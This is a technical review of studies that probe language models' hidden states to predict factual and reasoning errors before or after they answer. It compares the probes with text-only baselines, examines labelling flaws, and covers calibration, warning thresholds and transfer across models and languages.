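A question's difficulty cannot explain why one attempt at it succeeds and another fails. Kirin's looped-model study compared successful and failed attempts at the same question, as well as attempts at different questions. Its probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles.

Kirin chose the 48-token cutoff without looking at which answers were right. It was the longest cutoff at which at least 75% of training attempts had not yet stated an answer. In an earlier version of the test, the probe read everything before the line marked "final answer". A later audit found that 56% of the attempts stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer rather than predicting one.

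On the first set of puzzles, the probe did much better than simple measures of the model's confidence, but no better than the strongest reader of the text:

| Predictor, using the first 48 tokens | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities the model gave its own words | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, reading the text | 0.552 |
| Word frequencies | 0.641 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, reading the text | 0.770 |

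The DeBERTa result depends on the labelling. When Kirin labelled each attempt by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

On the second set, which had 1,164 harder puzzles, a detector using the word probabilities and six facts about the question had an AUROC of 0.681, and one using the hidden states had 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, though the results could not rule out an improvement of zero. One of the six facts was which option was correct. Kirin included it because the hidden states already contained that information, but a detector would not have it for a new question.

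Given a right and a wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the probe identified the right one 74% of the time, so it was not only measuring difficulty. But DeBERTa did almost as well from the text, at 72%, and a method based on word frequencies reached 75%. All three may have been detecting signs of a hurried answer. In 78% of all 237 such pairs, the wrong attempt reached its final answer sooner. The probe identified the right attempt in 76% of those pairs and 52% of the others.

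Every attempt at a question has the same prompt, so these comparisons do not show that a detector could work from the prompt alone. Kirin found that the prompt's hidden states in this model predicted little beyond the question's difficulty.

### ConfabQA and the training cutoff

Test sets can also make it hard to tell whether a probe detects what a model does not know or only what happened after its training. If a dataset combines famous older facts with recent events, the model will get most of the older questions right and most of the recent ones wrong. A probe can then predict errors from a question's mention of 2025. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) introduced the ConfabQA dataset to separate the two.

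ConfabQA has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts from before the cutoff, 153 are about obscure facts from before it, and 488 are about later facts. One obscure question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in the training data, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently names someone else. The model answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of the later ones.

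For each question, Kazei collected the hidden state at the last prompt token in every layer and trained probes on it. The study compares them with four prompt-only baselines. One uses the frequencies of words and word pairs. Another uses simple features such as length, the year mentioned and the number of capitalised words. A third adds the subject, and the last also adds the category (well-known, obscure or later), which is a human estimate of difficulty. The result that matters is the probe's margin over whichever baseline is most accurate:

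margin = accuracy of the best layer's probe − accuracy of the strongest prompt-only baseline

| Prediction, for Qwen3-1.7B | Questions | Majority class | Strongest prompt-only baseline | Probe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 296 | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure only | 153 | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
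| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 393 | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

The probe's advantage depends heavily on the baseline. Qwen failed to answer 549 of the 784 questions correctly, so always predicting failure is right 549 times. The strongest prompt-only baseline is right about 627 times and the probe about 646 times. The probe therefore gets about 97 more predictions right than always predicting failure, but the prompt and its category account for about 78 of these, and the hidden state adds only about 19.

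For the 549 failures, the probe had to predict whether Qwen would refuse or invent an answer. It was right 491 times, compared with about 450 for the strongest baseline and 402 for always predicting an invented answer. Using the hidden state therefore added about 41 correct predictions, almost half of the probe's improvement of 89 over always predicting an invented answer.

Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for each probe, so small margins can arise by chance. With shuffled labels, that choice alone produced an average margin of 0.6 points, and the top 5% of results exceeded 1.3. On balanced samples of all the questions, the correctness margin was 4.3 points, so the hidden state probably adds some information. But the margins within the obscure category and within the pre-cutoff questions could be zero.

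A refusal should be easier to predict than a correct answer, because the model determines whether it refuses, but whether its answer is right also depends on the world. The model's last hidden state determines the first word of its response. Qwen's refusals nearly always began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's direction corresponded most strongly to the word "as".

Pushing the hidden state in the probe's direction made 97% of previously wrong answers begin with typical refusal words, but only 30% became actual refusals. Forcing the answer to start with "As", without changing the hidden state, produced refusals 37% of the time. The probe therefore seems to detect how the answer will begin rather than whether the model knows the fact.

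The labels also affect the comparison. Qwen graded its own answers, and a stricter model with web search agreed with 87% of its grades. With the stricter grades, the correctness probe's lead over word frequencies rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points, while the refusal probe's lead fell from 7.7 to 3.9. The correctness probe now has the larger lead, which makes the contrast between refusal and correctness less certain, although word frequencies are not the strongest baseline for correctness. An automated audit of the 400 reference answers about later facts, which nobody has verified, flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise and 43 as ambiguous.

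### Llama's stronger correctness signal

Kazei repeated the tests on other models and on samples of PopQA and TriviaQA. The table gives margins over the strongest prompt-only baseline, in percentage points. The PopQA and TriviaQA figures are averages over 30 samples with equal numbers of successes and failures.

| Model | ConfabQA: correctness | ConfabQA: refusal or wrong | PopQA: correctness | TriviaQA: correctness |
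|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +2.4 | +7.4 | +4.4 | +9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | not tested | not tested | +5.8 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | +1.7 | +16.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.4 | +2.2 | +24.9 | +21.3 |

Researchers could have concluded that hidden states add little information beyond the question's text if they had tested only Qwen3-1.7B, or reported substantial self-knowledge if they had tested Llama on PopQA. Model size does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its hidden states still add little.

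Llama's margins on ConfabQA are low because the hidden state adds little to what the question's category already predicts. Llama answered only 0.2% of the questions about later facts correctly, so the category alone predicts most of its successes. It refused 97.5% of the later-fact questions it failed, which leaves little variation among those failures for the hidden state to predict.

Llama also refused 63% of the PopQA questions, so its correctness probe might have been detecting refusals. When Kazei removed the refusals, the margin fell only to 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA, so most of the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Kazei suggests that the signal comes from a stage of Llama 3's training that teaches the model to refuse questions it tends to get wrong. No such stage appears in the published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma. The explanation is plausible but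 untested, because the models differ in many other ways.

To test transfer, Kazei trained a correctness probe on each of the three datasets and applied it unchanged to the other two. Llama's probes beat the majority-class baseline by an average of 18.9 points on their own datasets and 15.2 points on the new ones, keeping about 81% of the margin. Gemma's average fell from 13.1 points above the baseline to 7.0 below it, and Qwen's fell from 8.7 above to 1.2 below. These comparisons don't use the prompt-only baselines, which are stronger than the majority class.

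Gemma's ConfabQA probe was only 38% accurate on PopQA, where always predicting the majority class was right 80% of the time. A poor threshold may partly explain this result, as with Ministral 8B in the tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Reporting the AUROC as well as the accuracy would show whether the threshold lowered the accuracy.

### Baselines that use the model's output

Detectors that examine a finished answer need a further control, because the text of the answer may reveal the error. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, 2026) had small language models write conclusions to logical arguments. A baseline using ten features of the written answer, including its length, format and completeness, matched or beat probes on the hidden states. These models often failed by writing fragments or incomplete conclusions, which are easy to recognise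 from the text alone.

Labelling answers by keyword matching made the probes look better than they were. With those labels, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.870 on new types of argument and the probe had 0.856. Two stronger language models then graded the answers more carefully, which cut the share counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. With the new labels, the ten features scored 0.947 and the probe only 0.818 for a 4-billion-parameter model. Keyword matching depends partly on how an answer is written, so a probe can predict the labels by detecting the same surface properties. Testing on new arguments does not reveal this problem if their labels have the same flaw.

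The ten features can be computed only after the model has written an answer, so they cannot replace a detector that runs before generation. But the researchers also tested probes at that stage, and a baseline using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe on new types of argument.

Villuri and colleagues suggest using the model's own output scores as another baseline, since they are also available before the first word is generated. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 proposed conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each followed from the premises. The model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Changing the threshold for "yes" raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter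 version, the gap was smaller, with AUROCs of 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the score difference. A probe can therefore detect knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's answers, but most of that information is also in the output scores.

### Whether predicting difficulty is enough

A warning can be useful even if it depends entirely on how hard the question is. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* describes a system that used probes to predict which of several models would solve each problem, then sent the problem to a suitable one. On a set of competition math problems, the system matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost, and this saving doesn't depend on whether the probes detect self-knowledge.

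In the same study, probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures on competition problems better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did, which suggests that the probes detect more than what people find hard. However, the text of a question can also indicate which questions a particular model will fail. When predicting whether a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would solve programming tasks, a predictor based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the linear probe. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe did better, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.86 for word frequencies.

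Seo and colleagues object that shortcuts based on the question fail when the questions change. Their ParaRel results support this, since the text encoder was useful on familiar subjects but barely better than chance on new ones. The objection matters less for a company whose customers keep asking similar questions.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts or make old ones inaccessible, but a text-only predictor will give the same prediction for the same question until someone retrains that predictor. A probe's score can change with the model, as KEEN's did when Gottesman and Geva taught Llama-2 7B about particular entities.

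Showing that a model detects its own missing knowledge takes stronger evidence than showing that a probe gives useful warnings. The probe has to beat predictors that use only the question's text, and it has to distinguish between questions of similar difficulty. The most relevant questions are those on which similar models disagree, which made up about a fifth of the factual questions Ashuach and colleagues tested. Difficulty alone is least helpful on these questions, but their probes were also much less accurate on them.

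## Wrong answers that look like recall inside the model

A model may compute a wrong answer in much the same way as a right one. Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly indicate whether a model is recalling something about the subject of a question, and are a much weaker sign of whether what it recalls is true. If they are right, most probes catch errors because a model processes a question differently when it knows almost nothing about the subject.

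One paper uses the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model that has learned this association may answer "Chicago" both when asked where Obama studied, which the paper counts as correct, and when asked where he was born, which was Honolulu. (Obama taught law in Chicago but studied elsewhere, so a question about where he taught would be a better example.) The model relies on the same association both times, so a detector that measures this reliance would rate both answers as equally low risk.

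The first version of *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models encode only patterns of recall, not truthfulness. The July 2026 revision says that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. This weaker claim fits the data better, because some probes could still partly separate the two kinds of answer.

### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

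The researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 short prompts, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The questions about cities are only examples. The dataset leaves out locations because a correct answer could name a city, a state or a country.

After grading the answers, they sorted the wrong ones in four steps:

1. Run the prompt normally and record the model's output probabilities.
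2. Run it again with attention from the subject's tokens blocked, so that later tokens cannot draw on the name.
3. Measure how far the probabilities shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
4. Compare this shift with the average shift for correct answers.

A wrong answer is an associated hallucination if its shift exceeds the average shift for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. For example, if that average is 0.4, a wrong answer with a shift of 0.5 is associated, and one with a shift of 0.1 is unassociated.

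| Model | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's.

### How similar the internal states are

Cheang and colleagues then compared the three groups at each stage of recall. At the subject's tokens in LLaMA, the hidden states were about as large before associated errors as before correct answers. They were smaller before unassociated errors, by about 5% in layers 10 to 15. In the middle layers, attention carried a strong signal from the subject to the last prompt token for correct answers and associated errors, and a weaker one for unassociated errors.

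The researchers measured how similar the hidden states within each group were at the last prompt token. In the early layers, the average cosine similarity was about 0.9 in all three groups. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Prompts with the same wording start with similar states at this position, and the states diverge as information about each subject arrives, so they stay similar when little information arrives.

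They also calculated a silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 when two groups form separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap. In LLaMA, the coefficient between errors and correct answers was 0.397 for unassociated errors and 0.002 for associated errors. This measure uses distances across the whole hidden state, so a probe might still find a single direction that partly separates two overlapping groups.

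### Detection results for each group

For each type of error, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, then tested them on 200 of each. The subject probe follows the design of KEEN, the entity-knowledge detector. Two other predictors, the probability of the answer and the subject's Wikipedia page views, used no internal states.

| AUROC | LLaMA: unassociated | LLaMA: associated | Mistral: unassociated | Mistral: associated |
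|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last subject token | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Last prompt token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Two of the Mistral rows are uncertain. The paper's appendix gives 0.89 and 0.59 for the subject probe, and 0.81 and 0.57 for page views.

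Every method does much worse on associated errors than on unassociated ones. Page views alone nearly match the high scores on unassociated errors, reaching 0.87 in LLaMA, where the best probe adds only 0.06. On associated errors, page views are no better than guessing, and the best probe adds 0.21. The hidden state therefore provides more information beyond popularity for the errors that are harder to detect, but detection of those errors is still poor.

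Changing the warning threshold does not solve the problem. At a threshold of 0.5, LLaMA's last-token probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, the figures were 60% and 32%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut the false alarms to 23%, but the probe caught only 43% of associated errors.

Comparing several sampled answers did not help much either. With five per prompt, a consistency score had an AUROC of 0.84 on LLaMA's unassociated errors and 0.62 on its associated ones. A model that strongly links Obama with Chicago may give the same wrong answer every time.

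### Why well-known subjects are harder

Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by page views. These are LLaMA's results for the least and most popular groups:

| Subject's popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

The model makes about half as many errors on the most popular subjects, but a much larger share of them are associated errors, which probes tend to miss. People probably ask about well-known subjects more often, so associated errors may be more common in use than in a dataset full of obscure names. Even in the most popular group, though, unassociated errors are more than twice as common as associated ones.

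The effect of an entity's popularity on accuracy varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the share of models' claims about an entity that are correct. From the least to the most popular entities, this share fell from 69% to 62% for GPT-5.4 but rose from 37% to 48% for DeepSeek V3.2. The GPT-5.4 result shows that a model can have more knowledge about famous entities and still make a larger share of false claims about them, but it does not show how many of those errors are associated.

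### How a pooled AUROC hides the weakness

Most studies report one AUROC for all errors. For any single risk score, this is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is:

pooled AUROC = (unassociated share × unassociated AUROC) + (associated share × associated AUROC)

Take 100 questions about the most popular subjects, with 34 unassociated and 14 associated errors. If a detector has AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.69 on the two groups, its pooled score is:

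(34 × 0.93 + 14 × 0.69) / 48 = 0.86

Now suppose that the detector can only guess on associated errors:

(34 × 0.93 + 14 × 0.50) / 48 = 0.80

A score of 0.80 would therefore look respectable despite a complete failure on 14 of the 48 errors. In the full LLaMA dataset, where associated errors are rarer, the same two calculations give 0.89 and 0.86. Someone who saw only the pooled score could easily mistake the difference for noise.

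These examples assume that one detector matches the scores of two probes, each trained for one kind of error. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA probes on both kinds together, the AUROC was only about 0.8. A detector would probably also score below 0.93 on the unassociated errors in the most popular group, because differences in popularity would help it less. The researchers recommend reporting the two groups separately.

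### Training a model to refuse

The same overlap limits refusal training, which fine-tunes a model to decline questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly.

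Training on associated errors instead did not fix this. The model then refused 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors.

If the rates from the first experiment held for the most popular subjects, the model would refuse about 47 of 100 questions, including 15 it would have answered correctly. It would give about 37 correct answers, 10 associated errors and 6 unassociated errors. Its accuracy on the questions it answers would rise from 52% to 69%. Because refusal would mainly remove unassociated errors, most of the remaining errors would now be associated ones, which are the hardest to detect.

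### What the labelling method builds in

Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers follows from how the researchers defined associated errors. They sorted the errors using attention from the subject, so, as they acknowledge, attention should look similar in both groups. They treat their interventions on the subject's hidden states as independent support, but information about the subject can reach the last prompt token only through attention, so damaging those states should matter whenever blocking the attention does. The comparisons of hidden-state size and page views are better evidence, because the sorting uses neither.

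The method may also select confident errors. If a model spreads its probability over hundreds of names, blocking the subject may produce another broad spread, so the shift is small. If the model puts most of its probability on one name, the shift can be much larger. This could partly explain why the answer's probability doesn't distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

LLaMA's last-token probe has an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), which is clearly above chance, so the hidden state contains some information that separates the two groups. This may be a weak signal of truth, but the choice of threshold could also explain it. Every associated error has a larger shift than the average correct answer, while many correct answers fall below that average. If half of the correct answers fell below it and the other half had the same distribution of shifts as the associated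 errors, a probe that measured only dependence on the subject, and not truth, would have an AUROC of 0.75. It would rank every associated error above the first half of the correct answers and do no better than chance on the second half.

The probe could also be using the type of question as a shortcut, for example if LLaMA makes more associated errors about birth dates than about mothers. A stronger test would compare correct answers and errors on the same type of question, with similar shifts in output. A score above 0.5 on that test would be better evidence that the hidden state contains information about truth.

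The "associated" label also covers different kinds of mistakes. Mistral 7B's wrong birth year for A. A. Milne may be an imprecise memory of the right fact, while answering "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace substitutes a different fact. Both answers depend on the subject, so the method could label both as associated.

### Evidence from other models and tasks

Cheang and colleagues tested two base models of similar size on short completions about people. Base models have not been trained to act as chat assistants. The results do not show how common associated errors are in long answers, larger models or models that reason before answering.

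Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this in a more controlled way. They trained small models on biographies of invented people and varied how often a surname determined a personal attribute, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. As the link grew stronger, linear probes and confidence measures became worse at detecting false answers. Models trained to refuse questions about unknown people also refused less often, and enlarging the models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not solve the problem.

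This experiment shows that an error can depend strongly on a person's name even when the model has learned nothing about that person. Under Cheang and colleagues' rule, such an error could count as associated, even though the model lacks the relevant knowledge and a retrieved document might correct the error.

Wang and colleagues found the same trend in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. They measured how often the entities in each question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Detectors did worse as this overlap increased, and most barely beat guessing in the group with the most overlap. In one error, a model said that the Association for Computing Machinery had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had elected her. "Computer scientist" overlapped about eight times as much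 with the wrong society as with the right one.

Chat training may make the problem worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 questions. The chat versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an assigned probability of at least 95%. These errors were most common for moderately obscure entities. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models, but only 0.51 in the chat models.

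Huang and colleagues also found that confident errors and confident correct answers settled on their final tokens at similar layers, and they conclude that the internal representations give no early warning of an error. Their experiment does not establish this, because they compared only answers that ended with very high confidence, which makes the two groups more alike, and they did not train a probe to separate them.

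### Methods that might separate the two groups

As a partial counterexample, Simhi and colleagues report that a probe trained on a particular model's own errors can detect, before the model answers, mistakes the model makes despite knowing the right answer. But some of these mistakes appeared under altered prompts and may not come from a strong association with the subject, so the result does not show that a probe can recognise errors that do.

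Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found a related division in 12 models, including Llama-3-70B. They trained probes to judge finished answers, then blocked attention from the key words of the question. This changed some of the probes' judgements, mostly for accurate answers about popular entities. The judgements that stayed the same were mostly about obscure entities and relied on information in the answer itself. Using different probes for the two cases raised AUROC by up to 10%, but the method needs an answer, so it cannot give a warning before generation.

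Another approach is to change the question and observe how the model's preference changes. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. Given a choice between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, the model picks Clapton, who was associated with the All-Stars, perhaps because it links him more strongly with Warner Bros.

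The method first neutralises each keyword in turn and measures how the model's preference between the two candidates changes. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the test on the rest. If "Warner Bros." caused the error, removing it should let the All-Stars clue move the model towards Stewart. If the original answer was right, removing the clue that supported it should leave the model without a clear preference. A classifier learns to recognise these patterns.

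On questions about scientists that Llama-3.1-8B had the knowledge to answer, this method reached an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.573 to 0.730 for three detectors that read internal states. Errors on these questions are cases of unused knowledge, like those that Hu and colleagues studied. Without further training, the classifier reached 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. On the GSM8K math problems, where errors may not depend on a single keyword, it scored 0.747, below the best internal-state detector at 0.806.

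These results suggest that intervening on the prompt can expose a misleading association that a single reading of the hidden state misses. But the method requires the model's chosen answer, a competing answer and many extra passes through the model. The prompt must also contain clues that can be removed separately. For example, "Barack Obama was born in the city of" contains little besides the name and the relation, and removing either would change the question.

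## Using a detector: data, thresholds, timing and response

Almost every early-warning detector reads hidden states, which only someone who runs the model can record. Customers of a closed model usually receive only text and perhaps some token probabilities, so they cannot use these detectors. For this reason, *Fast or Better?* (2025) calls retrieval triggers based on internal states impractical for many applications.

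An open model can sometimes stand in for a closed one. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) runs each question through the first 21 layers of Qwen2.5-7B and uses the hidden state at the last prompt token to choose which of several other models should answer. Simple classifiers on these states were competitive with more complex methods. But Qwen's hidden state contains nothing about what another model knows. Ashuach and colleagues could predict one model's success from another's hidden states mainly because the two usually failed on the same questions.

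The software that serves a model may not expose its hidden states, even if the model is open. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) modified vLLM, a program for running language models, so that their probe could read hidden states during generation. Running a probe adds very little delay. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured less than a millisecond per task for a probe that predicts whether a model needs a tool such as web search.

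### Training data and layers

To train a detector, a developer needs the monitored model's graded answers to questions like those users will ask. The difference-of-means probe was useful with only 160 questions, but most systems use more. Sun and colleagues trained on 900 tasks, and *Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used 26,060 examples for a detector that triggers document searches. The number of wrong answers also matters. If a model gets 10% of 900 questions wrong, the probe has only 90 errors to learn from.

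Chat software adds several formatting tokens after the user's message, so the developer should use the development set to choose the token position as well as the layer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* searches over both and reports that its probes are sensitive to the position. Sun and colleagues give the probe the hidden states from all layers, so they don't have to choose one.

A probe needs to be rechecked whenever the model's weights change. In Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuning experiment, grading a new sample of answers would have revealed the drop in accuracy that KEEN's scores did not reflect.

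Some detectors need more than graded answers:

| Detector | What it needs | What it can warn of |
|---|---|---|
| Test for one fact (REMEDI) | Hidden state at the entity's name, a trained editor, the correct attribute and a distractor | The model does not encode that fact, whether from training or from the prompt |
| Entity score (KEEN) | Hidden state at the entity's name, and the model's accuracy on several questions about each training entity | The model knows little about the entity |
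| Known-entity and unknown-entity features | A sparse autoencoder for the model, and lists of known and unknown entities | The name is unfamiliar to the model |
| Correctness probe | Hidden state at the last prompt token, and graded answers | This answer is likely to be wrong |
| Conflict probe | Hidden state at the last prompt token, and passages that support or contradict the model's closed-book answers | The prompt contradicts what the model learned |
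| Source probe | The same contradicting passages, and a record of which source each answer followed | The model will ignore the prompt |
| Text-only predictor | The question's text and graded answers, but no hidden states | The model often fails on questions of this kind |
| Answer probe | Hidden state at the end of a finished answer, and graded answers | The answer that the model has just written is likely to be wrong |

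### What a warning means at different error rates

Suppose a detector catches 70% of errors and flags 20% of correct answers. Its results on 1,000 questions depend on how often the model is wrong:

| Model's error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Warnings that are justified | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 196 | 7% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 70 | 180 | 28% | 4% |
| 40% | 280 | 120 | 70% | 20% |

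For an error rate e, the share of justified warnings is:

0.7e / [0.7e + 0.2(1 − e)]

As the error rate rises from 10% to 40%, warnings go from mostly false to mostly justified, but unflagged answers, which were fairly safe at 10%, become wrong one time in five.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports similar rates for a probe that predicts whether GPT-OSS needs a tool for its next step. The probe caught 760 of the 1,027 steps that needed one (74%) and raised false alarms on 225 of the 966 that did not (23%). Because about half of the steps needed a tool, 77% of the alerts were right. If only 10% of steps needed one, 26% of the same probe's alerts would be right.

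The share of errors the detector catches can also change. It would probably fall if users asked mostly about famous people, because more of the errors would then come from strong associations, which probes often miss.

### Calibration

A probe's score may rank questions well without being a probability. A risk score is calibrated if, among all the questions given a risk of 30%, the model gets about 30% wrong. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* calibrates its probes with Platt scaling, which converts a raw score s into a probability using two numbers, a and b, fitted on validation data:

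risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses isotonic regression instead. This method fits a series of steps to the error rates observed at different scores, so that the estimated risk never falls as the score rises. It assumes less about the shape of the relationship, but it gives many questions the same risk, which limits where a threshold can go. Neither method improves how well a probe ranks questions.

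Calibration also depends on the error rate. If right and wrong answers keep the same distributions of scores but the error rate changes, a developer can correct the risk using odds (the chance of an error divided by the chance of a correct answer):

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new error rate / odds at the old error rate)

For example, a developer calibrates a probe where the model is wrong 40% of the time, then uses it where the model is wrong 10% of the time. The odds of an error fall from 2/3 to 1/9, a factor of six. A question with a 50% risk of error, or odds of 1, now has odds of 1/6 and a risk of 14%.

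### Setting the threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on what the system does after a warning. Let L be the cost of giving a wrong answer and c the cost of responding to a warning, for example by searching the web. Suppose that the response corrects a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability h. For a question with risk p, responding is worthwhile if:

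p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × h × L

This gives a threshold of:

p > (c/L + h) / (r + h)

If a search costs a twentieth as much as a wrong answer (c/L = 0.05), corrects 60% of errors (r = 0.60) and spoils 5% of right answers (h = 0.05), the threshold is (0.05 + 0.05) / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 15%. If the response is instead to ask a person who is always right, r is 1 and h is 0, so the threshold is c/L.

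The risk of making a good answer worse can matter more than the price of a search. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 entities from real chat logs, with and without web search. Searching improved the factuality of 44% of the 350 descriptions that were weak without it, but reduced the factuality of 32% of the 150 that were already good. If every change mattered equally, the formula would give a threshold of 0.32 / (0.44 + 0.32), or 42%, even if searches were free.

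A system with a fixed budget does not need this calculation. If it can run 200 searches for 1,000 questions, it can use them on the 200 questions with the highest risk, which requires a good ranking but no calibration.

### A change of language

In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) tested whether probes trained on English or Hindi work on Hinglish, which mixes the two languages within a sentence. Singh made the Hinglish questions by replacing content words in Hindi questions with English ones, aiming to replace 40%. Every question came with a passage containing the answer, so most errors were failures to use the prompt rather than missing knowledge. The probes read either the last prompt token or the last answer token.

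| AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English probe on English, last prompt token | 0.769 | 0.755 | 0.771 |
| English probe on Hinglish, last prompt token | 0.898 | 0.917 | 0.876 |
| Hindi probe on Hinglish, last prompt token | 0.953 | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| English probe on Hinglish, last answer token | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.934 |
| Hindi probe on Hinglish, last answer token | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.964 |

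Singh concludes that the signal persists when languages are mixed. But the English probes did better on Hinglish than on English, which suggests that the Hinglish labels were unusually easy to predict. Llama's share of correct answers fell from 86.4% in English to 24.4% in Hinglish, Qwen's from 81.5% to 5.9%, and Mistral's from 60.9% to under 1%. Singh counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, so a correct reply in English would be marked wrong if the reference was in Hindi. The probes may therefore have been partly predicting which language the model would answer in. The small number of correct answers also makes these AUROCs imprecise.

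Even if the ranking transfers, the probability that a flagged or unflagged answer is wrong changes with the overall error rate. By these labels, Qwen's error rate rose from 18.5% to 94.1% in Hinglish. If a detector still caught 70% of errors and flagged 20% of correct answers, 86% of the unflagged Hinglish answers would be wrong.

### Warning before or after the answer

Waiting for the answer raised every AUROC in Singh's transfer tests, by 0.01 to 0.06. Alkiek and colleagues found larger differences on three sets of multiple-choice questions. MedQA and MedMCQA consist of medical exam questions, and BBH contains general reasoning problems. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 4B so that its hidden states would better predict whether its answers were right, then trained linear probes at the last prompt token and the last answer token. As a baseline, they trained ModernBERT, a text encoder,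 on the questions alone. These are the AUROCs when Qwen answered without reasoning at length first:

| Predictor | MedQA | MedMCQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the question | 0.540 | 0.573 | 0.714 |
| Last prompt token, original model | 0.594 | 0.611 | 0.735 |
| Last prompt token, fine-tuned model | 0.639 | 0.655 | 0.762 |
| Last answer token, original model | 0.716 | 0.680 | 0.752 |
| Last answer token, fine-tuned model | 0.840 | 0.759 | 0.914 |

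On BBH, the question's text predicts errors almost as well as the original model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. On MedQA, the text is nearly useless, perhaps because success there depends on whether the model knows a particular fact. The hidden state does better but is still a weak predictor, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.64. Waiting for the answer before predicting errors helps much more after fine-tuning, which changed the accuracy of the answers by at most 1.7 percentage points.

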